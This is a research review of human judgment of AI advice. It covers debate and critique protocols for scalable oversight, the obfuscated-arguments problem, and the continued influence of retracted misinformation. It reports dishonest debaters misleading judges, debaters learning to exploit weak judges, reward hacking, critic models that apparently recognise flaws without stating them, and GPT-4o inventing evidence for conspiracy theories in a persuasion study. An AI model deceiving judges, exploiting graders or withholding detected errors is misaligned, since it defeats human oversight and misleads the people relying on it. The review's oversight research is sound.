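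No experiment described here meets these conditions. Every prediction in Rosbach and colleagues' study came with an explanation. Wies and colleagues compared explained with unexplained advice for correct advice that conflicted with the doctor's first diagnosis. Doctors accepted it in 199 of 359 cases with an explanation and 189 without, a difference of 3 percentage points. The data are public, so researchers could make the same comparison for wrong advice that matched the first diagnosis, although the two-option problem would remain.

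So far, there is evidence that agreement and explanations can each raise acceptance, but not that one amplifies the other. Doctors who received explained advice kept 87% of their wrong diagnoses when the AI made the same mistake, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. If doctors would keep most of these diagnoses even without explanations, amplification might be easier to detect in their confidence, which explanations can also raise. A doctor who has already settled on a wrong diagnosis may become confident enough to cancel the test that would have revealed the error.

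## Debate and critique experiments on restoring accuracy

A doctor who keeps a wrong diagnosis because the AI agrees with it has nobody to object. Debate adds a second adviser who argues for the opposing answer, while critique has a model point out flaws in an answer without having to defend another. Either might help people catch errors, but people who hear objections to every answer may also reject more right ones.

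### The argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who picks the one that said the most useful true things. Their argument has four steps:

1. **It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.** A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it breaks down.
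2. **Honesty therefore wins.** If a good opponent can expose any lie, both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.
3. **Training can find this strategy.** Systems that practise against copies of themselves have mastered games such as Go, and might learn to debate honestly in the same way.
4. **The judge can settle what remains.** The debaters narrow their disagreement until they reach a point that a person can check.

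The disease test shows how this might work. One debater defends the answer of 95%. The opponent replies that 5% of the 99,900 healthy people, or 4,995, get false alarms, while 99 people are ill and test positive. The first debater must then dispute a multiplication that the judge can do, or explain why the healthy people don't count.

Debate could also settle questions that are too large for the judge to work through. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below a billion. The debater also gives the count for each half of the range, and the opponent says which half is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

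Irving and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. A judge who can check only short proofs can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers come with such proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but that might take an enormous amount of time.

Their first experiment used an image classifier as the judge. It had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 89% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74% if the liar could change which digit it claimed. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so deceiving the judge was harder than it is in conversation.

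*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, points out that the first step of the argument may fail in some debates, because misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the right answer. Irving and colleagues themselves worried about belief bias, since a judge who already believes the lie may dismiss any reply to it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

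In the debate about primes, the opponent has to know which half of the range is wrong. But Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, although neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this case. In their debates about physics questions, though, they could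 construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and nobody knows which, checking a random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound 1,000-step argument, and the judge has almost no way to tell the two cases apart.

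Barnes and Christiano found remedies for simpler tricks, but none for obfuscated arguments. To stop debaters from later changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, for example, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the opponent's role. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, now called the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true, both separately and in combination. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Apart from a small reward for agreeing with the estimator's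 first estimate, the prover scores only by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while putting the chance that all ten are true at zero. The claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The estimator can therefore win without finding the false claim.

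The drawback is that an estimator can also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part. An honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a ρ-stable argument satisfies

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, and in the worst case a 1% doubt about each step is enough to defeat it.

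The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are right, so it avoids overreliance but causes some underreliance. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability. The theorem applies to idealised algorithms and assumes that the final human judgment is correct, so it can't show whether real people would judge such debates well.

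### Debates about stories

The best-known experiments with people use difficult multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers keep only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. One debater has to defend the wrong answer, whereas Irving and colleagues' proposal allows both debaters to choose the same answer.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for each answer in up to 500 characters and support it with quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. On about half the questions, they were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the quotations added, and 72% with both the quotations and the arguments added. The arguments did not help on the other questions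 either. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

Adding a round of replies didn't help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team gave selected judges up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for those who saw only the story and quotations. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, both groups were wrong about 13–14% of the time.

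Results were better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where judges could not read the story. In that study, 19 people, most of them from a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges saw only the arguments and software-verified quotations, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop. They were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), in which a single adviser defended an assigned answer. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

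Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges read three rounds of debate with verified quotations.

| | Access to the story | Rounds | No assistance | Consultancy | Debate |
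|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parrish, first experiment** | 90 seconds | 1 | 68% | n/a | 72% |
| **Parrish, second experiment** | Up to 5 minutes | 2 | 75% | n/a | 72% |
| **Michael, human advisers** | Quotations only | 2.7 on average | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| **Michael, GPT-4** | Quotations only | 3.8 on average | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| **Khan, GPT-4-Turbo** | Quotations only | 3 | 60% | 78% | 88% |

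In the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the judges listed under "No assistance" also saw quotations. Michael and colleagues had no separate group without advisers, but their judges gave each answer a probability close to 50% before reading any arguments.

### What made the later debates work

The most important difference between the experiments is probably the judges' access to the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search it themselves, so the debaters had less to tell them. In the later experiments, judges could learn about the story only from the advisers. Much of the gain over no assistance must therefore come from quotations and other information about the story, which a single adviser can also provide. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over no assistance, and debate added another 10.

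In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right more often in human debates than in consultancies, even though the debates revealed only 61% as much of the story. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal that evidence.

The debaters' skill also seems to matter. GPT-4 revealed about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and engaged less with its opponent's arguments. Judges also rejected 87% of the wrong answers it defended as a consultant, compared with 60% of those defended by human consultants. In Khan and colleagues' tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least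 when debaters can quote a source the judge trusts. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

There is less evidence that the number of rounds matters. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did no better when they could question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that model judges were equally accurate after one and two turns. It also found that debaters helped judges more than pairs of consultants, each trained separately to persuade, even in a single turn when neither side could reply to the other. Training against an opponent may therefore improve the arguments themselves. A second round can still be useful, since a quarter of the wrong judgments in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from judges who had stopped after the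 first.

The judges also differed. Parrish and colleagues' first experiment used 194 online workers, whereas Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. Ordinary users might find debates less helpful than these selected judges did.

### Debate compared with an ordinary assistant

Debate has an advantage in these comparisons because the consultant is wrong half the time, far more often than a good assistant would be. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted about 88% of the right answers that human consultants defended and 40% of the wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser who was right about 86% of the time would bring judges to 84% accuracy, the same as debate:

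0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60% ≈ 84%

If the adviser were more reliable than that, judges would do better without the debate, though they would still accept 40% of the adviser's errors. Debate is therefore most attractive when the adviser is unreliable, when nobody knows how reliable it is, or when accepting a single error would do great harm.

None of these experiments compared debate with a model that was simply trying to answer correctly. That comparison would require using the model's natural errors and having one debater defend the answer the model gave.

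### Contested claims and mistaken beliefs

Few people have strong opinions about a science-fiction story they haven't read, but two studies tested debate on topics where many participants already held beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues used claims about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

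| Judges who were right | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rahman, mainstream judges** | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| **Carro, all judges** | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Less than half of this gap came from debate improving on their first judgments, and most of the rest came from consultancy making them less accurate. Debate also helped sceptical judges, whose accuracy rose from 62% to 69%. Consultants who agreed with a judge's first answer raised accuracy only from 60.0% to 61.3%.

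The improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment was probably smaller than it looks. Judges in the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so guessing again would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply that this group had 92 people, too few to rule out that its 57.6% accuracy was due to chance. But two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Accuracy across the three groups rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence of a real but modest gain.

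Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining independent judgments worked better. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Judges' confidence was a less useful guide to accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment than in the story experiments. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgments in which people were less than 75% sure, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy was 94%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, keeping only judgments with at least 85% confidence left 28% of them, and a quarter of those were wrong. This may be partly because the debaters in that experiment, both versions of Claude Opus 4.5, had no source text that software could check their quotations against. Judges in both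 experiments answered soon after the debate, so the results don't show whether the losing argument influenced them later.

Debate didn't consistently help model judges. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper models can't assume that debate will make those models more accurate.

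Carro and colleagues also describe two training experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns rewards without doing the task properly.

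### Critiques of an answer

A critic has an easier task than a debater because it only has to find something wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise short summaries of a text. Evaluators then listed as many flaws as they could find, and some evaluators had eight critiques from the model to help them.

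The researchers realised that evaluators might be accepting bad critiques of good summaries, so they asked people to write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect, and then to check whether the evaluators had found it.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted flaw found** | 27% | 45% |
| **Share of objections that were valid** | 73% | 71% |
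| **Valid objections per summary** | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Evaluators found many more of the planted flaws when they had critiques, but still missed more than half. They also raised more objections, and the share that were valid hardly changed. The averages imply that the number of invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Evaluators also became harsher on summaries that the model had written. They found fault with 78% of them instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This alone doesn't show better judgment, because the model had to produce critiques even when it detected no flaws, and reading eight criticisms could lower an evaluator's opinion of a good summary.

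Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. However, models seemed to recognise some flaws that they didn't state, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this became less common as models grew. A critic may therefore fail to warn people about an error that it has in some sense detected.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of that data wasn't code.

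The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. Debate can also filter them out, because whoever defends the answer can reply to an unfair objection.

### Better judgment or more rejection

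In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges accepted the consultant's answer 88% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.5, so judges were too ready to believe the consultant. If an opponent had only made them more sceptical, their accuracy could have risen from 74% to about 76% at most. With debate it was 84%, which corresponds to a d' of about 2.0 for a judge who favours neither side. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that most of the gain came from judges getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

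Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations, by contrast, seem only to have made people more sceptical, and they included no source that people could check. An opponent seems to help most by revealing a fact that the other side can't explain away, such as a verified quotation. If both arguments are equally convincing and equally hard to check, the judge has reason to doubt both answers but no better way to choose between them.

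Like positive results on the disease test, a critic's objections are less often justified when errors are rare. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, the critic objects to 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so half of its objections are justified. If only 10 answers are wrong, it objects to 9 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so only about 8% of its objections are justified. As models make fewer errors, an evaluator who trusts every objection will reject more right answers than wrong ones, but one who learns to ignore objections will accept wrong answers that the critic caught.

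## Experiments on influence that remains after refutation

Someone who rejects a wrong answer after hearing a critic may still believe the reasoning behind it. Suppose a person believes the 95% in the disease test until a doctor tells them that the correct figure is 2%. Later they read about another disease that affects 1 person in 500, and a test for it that detects 98% of cases and wrongly flags 4% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 5% chance of having this disease, but a person who still reasons as the model did will say 96%.

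In these experiments, people come to believe something and learn only afterwards that it was wrong, whereas a judge in a debate hears the counterargument before giving a verdict.

### Theories that outlast their evidence

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether people give up a theory when they learn that its evidence was invented. In the second of two experiments, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including each one's answers to questions about taking risks. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and for the other half, cautious ones. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern, for example that a good firefighter has to brave danger to save lives, or that impulsive people make bad firefighters.

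The researchers next told two-thirds of the students that both cases were fictitious and that chance had decided which version they read. Finally, all the students gave their own view of the true relationship. On one measure, they estimated how often good and bad firefighters would make the risky choice in five new situations. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points:

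| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No refutation** | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| **Refutation, wrote an explanation** | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| **Refutation, no explanation** | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

A fully effective refutation would have closed the gap. Almost half of it remained among students who hadn't written an explanation, and more than four-fifths among those who had. The effect of explaining was significant when the researchers combined their three measures (p ≈ 0.007), although it wasn't significant on one of the measures.

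Each group had only ten students. Every group that wrote an explanation also heard the refutation, so explaining may have strengthened the belief beforehand rather than made it harder to remove. In the first experiment, where everyone wrote an explanation, students who gave a general reason kept more of their belief than those who merely restated the two cases. This correlation was weaker and not statistically significant in the second experiment.

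The students seem to have understood and accepted the refutation, but they still thought their theory was true. One of them warned the researchers that the experiment would fail, because nobody could believe the opposite relationship. Anderson and colleagues concede that keeping the theory can be reasonable, since an invented case may remind someone of a real reason. But the two groups held opposite views because of evidence they knew was worthless, and they couldn't both be right.

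Once someone has thought of a reason why risk-takers make good firefighters, the reason no longer depends on the two cases. *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* suggests that belief depends on how easily causal arguments for each side come to mind. An AI's explanation could supply such an argument.

### A story with a retraction

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, studied continued influence, the lasting effect of corrected information, with a design that has become standard:

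1. **Story.** Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids.
2. **Retraction.** A later statement says that flammable liquids did not cause the fire.
3. **Inference questions.** Participants answer questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?", and the researchers count the answers that rely on the retracted cause.

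Other participants read the story without the retraction or without any mention of the liquids. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people who read the retraction usually rely on the liquids less than people who read about them without a retraction, but often more than people whose story never mentioned them.

The questions are indirect because people can remember the retraction when asked about it and still use the retracted cause to explain the explosions. Similarly, a person might agree that 95% was wrong and still answer 96% on the next test.

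### Why the retracted cause survives

Johnson and Seifert found that people who read a correction immediately after the false information made as many inferences from the false information as people who read the correction later in the story. This result counts against an older theory of continued influence, in which people draw conclusions from the false information while they read, store them, and later fail to find and change them all. If that theory were right, an early correction should work better, because there would be fewer conclusions to change.

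Two other accounts have more support. The first is that the retraction leaves a gap in the person's model of events, since nothing explains the fire without the flammable liquids, and that people would rather keep a discredited cause than have none. The second is that the false information stays in memory and the correction doesn't come to mind when people need it.

Some of the evidence for the gap account comes from a conference paper in which Johnson and Seifert varied the role of the discredited information. People used it in their inferences if it gave the story a cause, but not if the story only mentioned it in passing. *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of how retracted allegations affect impressions of a person, describes mixed results in that area and suggests a similar reason, which is that a list of unrelated facts about someone has no causal story that depends on the false allegation.

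Influence remains even when people remember the retraction well. The retrieval account can explain this if people who recall a correction when asked about it don't necessarily think of it when they answer a different question. Warnings fit this account too, since they could prompt people to search their memory. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that the effect was smaller when people were given a detailed warning about it before the story.

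The accounts don't exclude each other, and neither predicts how large the effect will be. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a very small influence on average after correction (r = −0.05, p = 0.045), equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), put the remaining effect at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, more than seven times as large. Both found that some influence remains, but their estimates differ too much for either average to be a good guide to a particular case.

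Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had come across it several times, or when time passed before the correction. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. Chan and colleagues found that more of the misinformation survived when people had thought of reasons to support it, as in the firefighter experiment. A person who trusts an AI and has worked out for themselves why its answer makes sense would therefore be hard to correct.

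### Supplying another cause

If people keep a false cause because nothing else explains the event, a correction should work better if it offers another cause. Johnson and Seifert found that an alternative cause reduced the influence of the retracted one. In the warehouse story, for example, evidence of arson would give readers another explanation for the fire, so they could stop blaming the flammable liquids.

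According to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, two meta-analyses confirm that alternative explanations help but rarely remove the influence completely. Their success doesn't prove the gap account, because a second cause also gives people something else to retrieve when asked about the fire.

In the disease test, telling a person that the answer isn't 95% leaves them with no idea what a positive result means. Telling them that it's 2% corrects the number but doesn't explain what was wrong with the reasoning. A better correction would add that most positive results come from healthy people because the disease is rare, which is reasoning they can use for other rare diseases too. But the person has to be able to follow the new explanation, or the old one will remain the only one they understand.

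### Removing the AI or refuting it

Experiments with AI have used two procedures that are easy to confuse. In some, researchers remove the AI and test whether people repeat its errors. Nobody tells these people that the AI was wrong, so they have no particular reason to change their minds. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this with unexplained advice, and Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, did it with explained advice. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instead explicitly refuted what the AI had said.

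| | What happened before the final test | Time of the final test | Compared people with and without an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Refutation | Same session | Yes, one they wrote themselves |
| Johnson and Seifert | Retraction | After the story | No |
| Vicente and Matute | AI removed | Next phase of the task | No, nobody saw one |
| Spitzer and colleagues | AI removed | Next phase of the task | Yes, one they read |
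| Costello and colleagues | Refutation | Same session | No, everyone saw arguments |

### Errors that people repeat without the AI

Vicente and Matute had people sort images of tissue samples into positive and negative for an invented disease. The rule was simple. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled one type, in which the two colours were split 40 to 60. In two of the experiments, some participants used the AI first and then continued without it:

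| Errors on the type the AI mislabelled | With the AI | After its removal | People with no AI help so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 2** | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| **Experiment 3** | 37% | 33% | 7% |

People also carried the error over to new samples that were half dark and half light. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI put an average of 3.7 of these 5 samples in the category that matched its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who hadn't.

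The AI gave no explanations, so wrong answers alone can evidently leave a lasting effect. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the labels, or needed time to start looking carefully again. They describe the influence as long-term, but the second phase immediately followed the first. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, reports that warnings reduce the effect.

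### Wrong explanations for right answers

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations have a lasting effect separate from that of its answers. They had 160 people classify photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone judged 12 buildings in the main task, most of them with an AI's help, and then 6 more alone. The AI's answers were always right, but one group saw incorrect explanations, which attributed features visible in the photo to the wrong style. Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

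| | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| **Answer alone** | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| **Correct explanation** | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| **Incorrect explanation** | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Once the AI was gone, people who had seen incorrect explanations were about as accurate as people who had seen only answers, and the two groups' accuracy had fallen by almost the same amount (22.7 and 22.5 points). These results don't support the researchers' prediction that incorrect explanations would make people less accurate without the AI. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports impaired knowledge of how to do the task, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) repeats the claim.

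The descriptions give better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), although they didn't score significantly lower than the other two groups. They may have learned to recognise the styles from the correct answers while picking up false ideas about what distinguishes them. Because every answer was correct, the experiment can't show whether an explanation for a wrong answer makes the error last longer.

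### Conspiracy theories and corrections

Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Those who heard the case for the theory then read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, and had a second conversation in which another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. The table shows the change in belief since the start, on a scale from 0 to 100:

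| | Study 1, safeguards removed | Study 2, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| **After the AI argued for the theory** | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| **After the correction** | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| **After the AI argued against the theory (other participants)** | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The correction more than reversed the persuasion, but because people started out uncertain about the theory, this doesn't rule out continued influence. People who heard only the case against the theory ended up 6 to 10 points more sceptical than people who heard the case for it and then the correction. Some influence may have survived the correction, or the correction may have been a weaker argument against the theory because it dealt with particular false claims. A group that heard the same correction without the earlier persuasion would help to settle this.

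The corrections had an advantage because they came within minutes, answered each false claim and could offer an alternative. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after a correction that explained the trails as ordinary condensation. Participants had also just confirmed they understood that they had probably seen false claims, so some may have reported less belief than they had.

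A correction that targets false claims has less to correct when the explanation is misleading but true. In a third study, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. About 6% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were still clearly false, yet it raised belief in them by 4.6 points. The explanation in the disease test would also pass a fact-check, so a correction has to supply the information that the explanation leaves out.

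### What happens after a delay

All the AI experiments in the table tested people within a single session. Over weeks, people might forget the false explanation, the correction or both, and the error could return if they forget the correction first. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about two recent attacks on American political figures. One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was still lower in some analyses but not in others. The participants hadn't picked up their beliefs from an AI's explanation, so the study provides little evidence about whether such an explanation would still influence people after it was refuted.

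No experiment here compares refuted AI answers that came with an explanation to refuted answers that came without one. Researchers could do this with the disease test by showing people the 95% alone or with its explanation, telling everyone that the correct figure is 2%, and asking about the second disease a month later. Suppose 40% of people who never saw the 95% make the same error on the new question, compared with 45% of those who saw it alone and 60% of those who also saw the explanation. The answer would then account for 5 points of the remaining influence and the explanation for another 15. If another group also learned why most positive results come from healthy people, the experiment would show how much of those 20 points an alternative explanation can remove.
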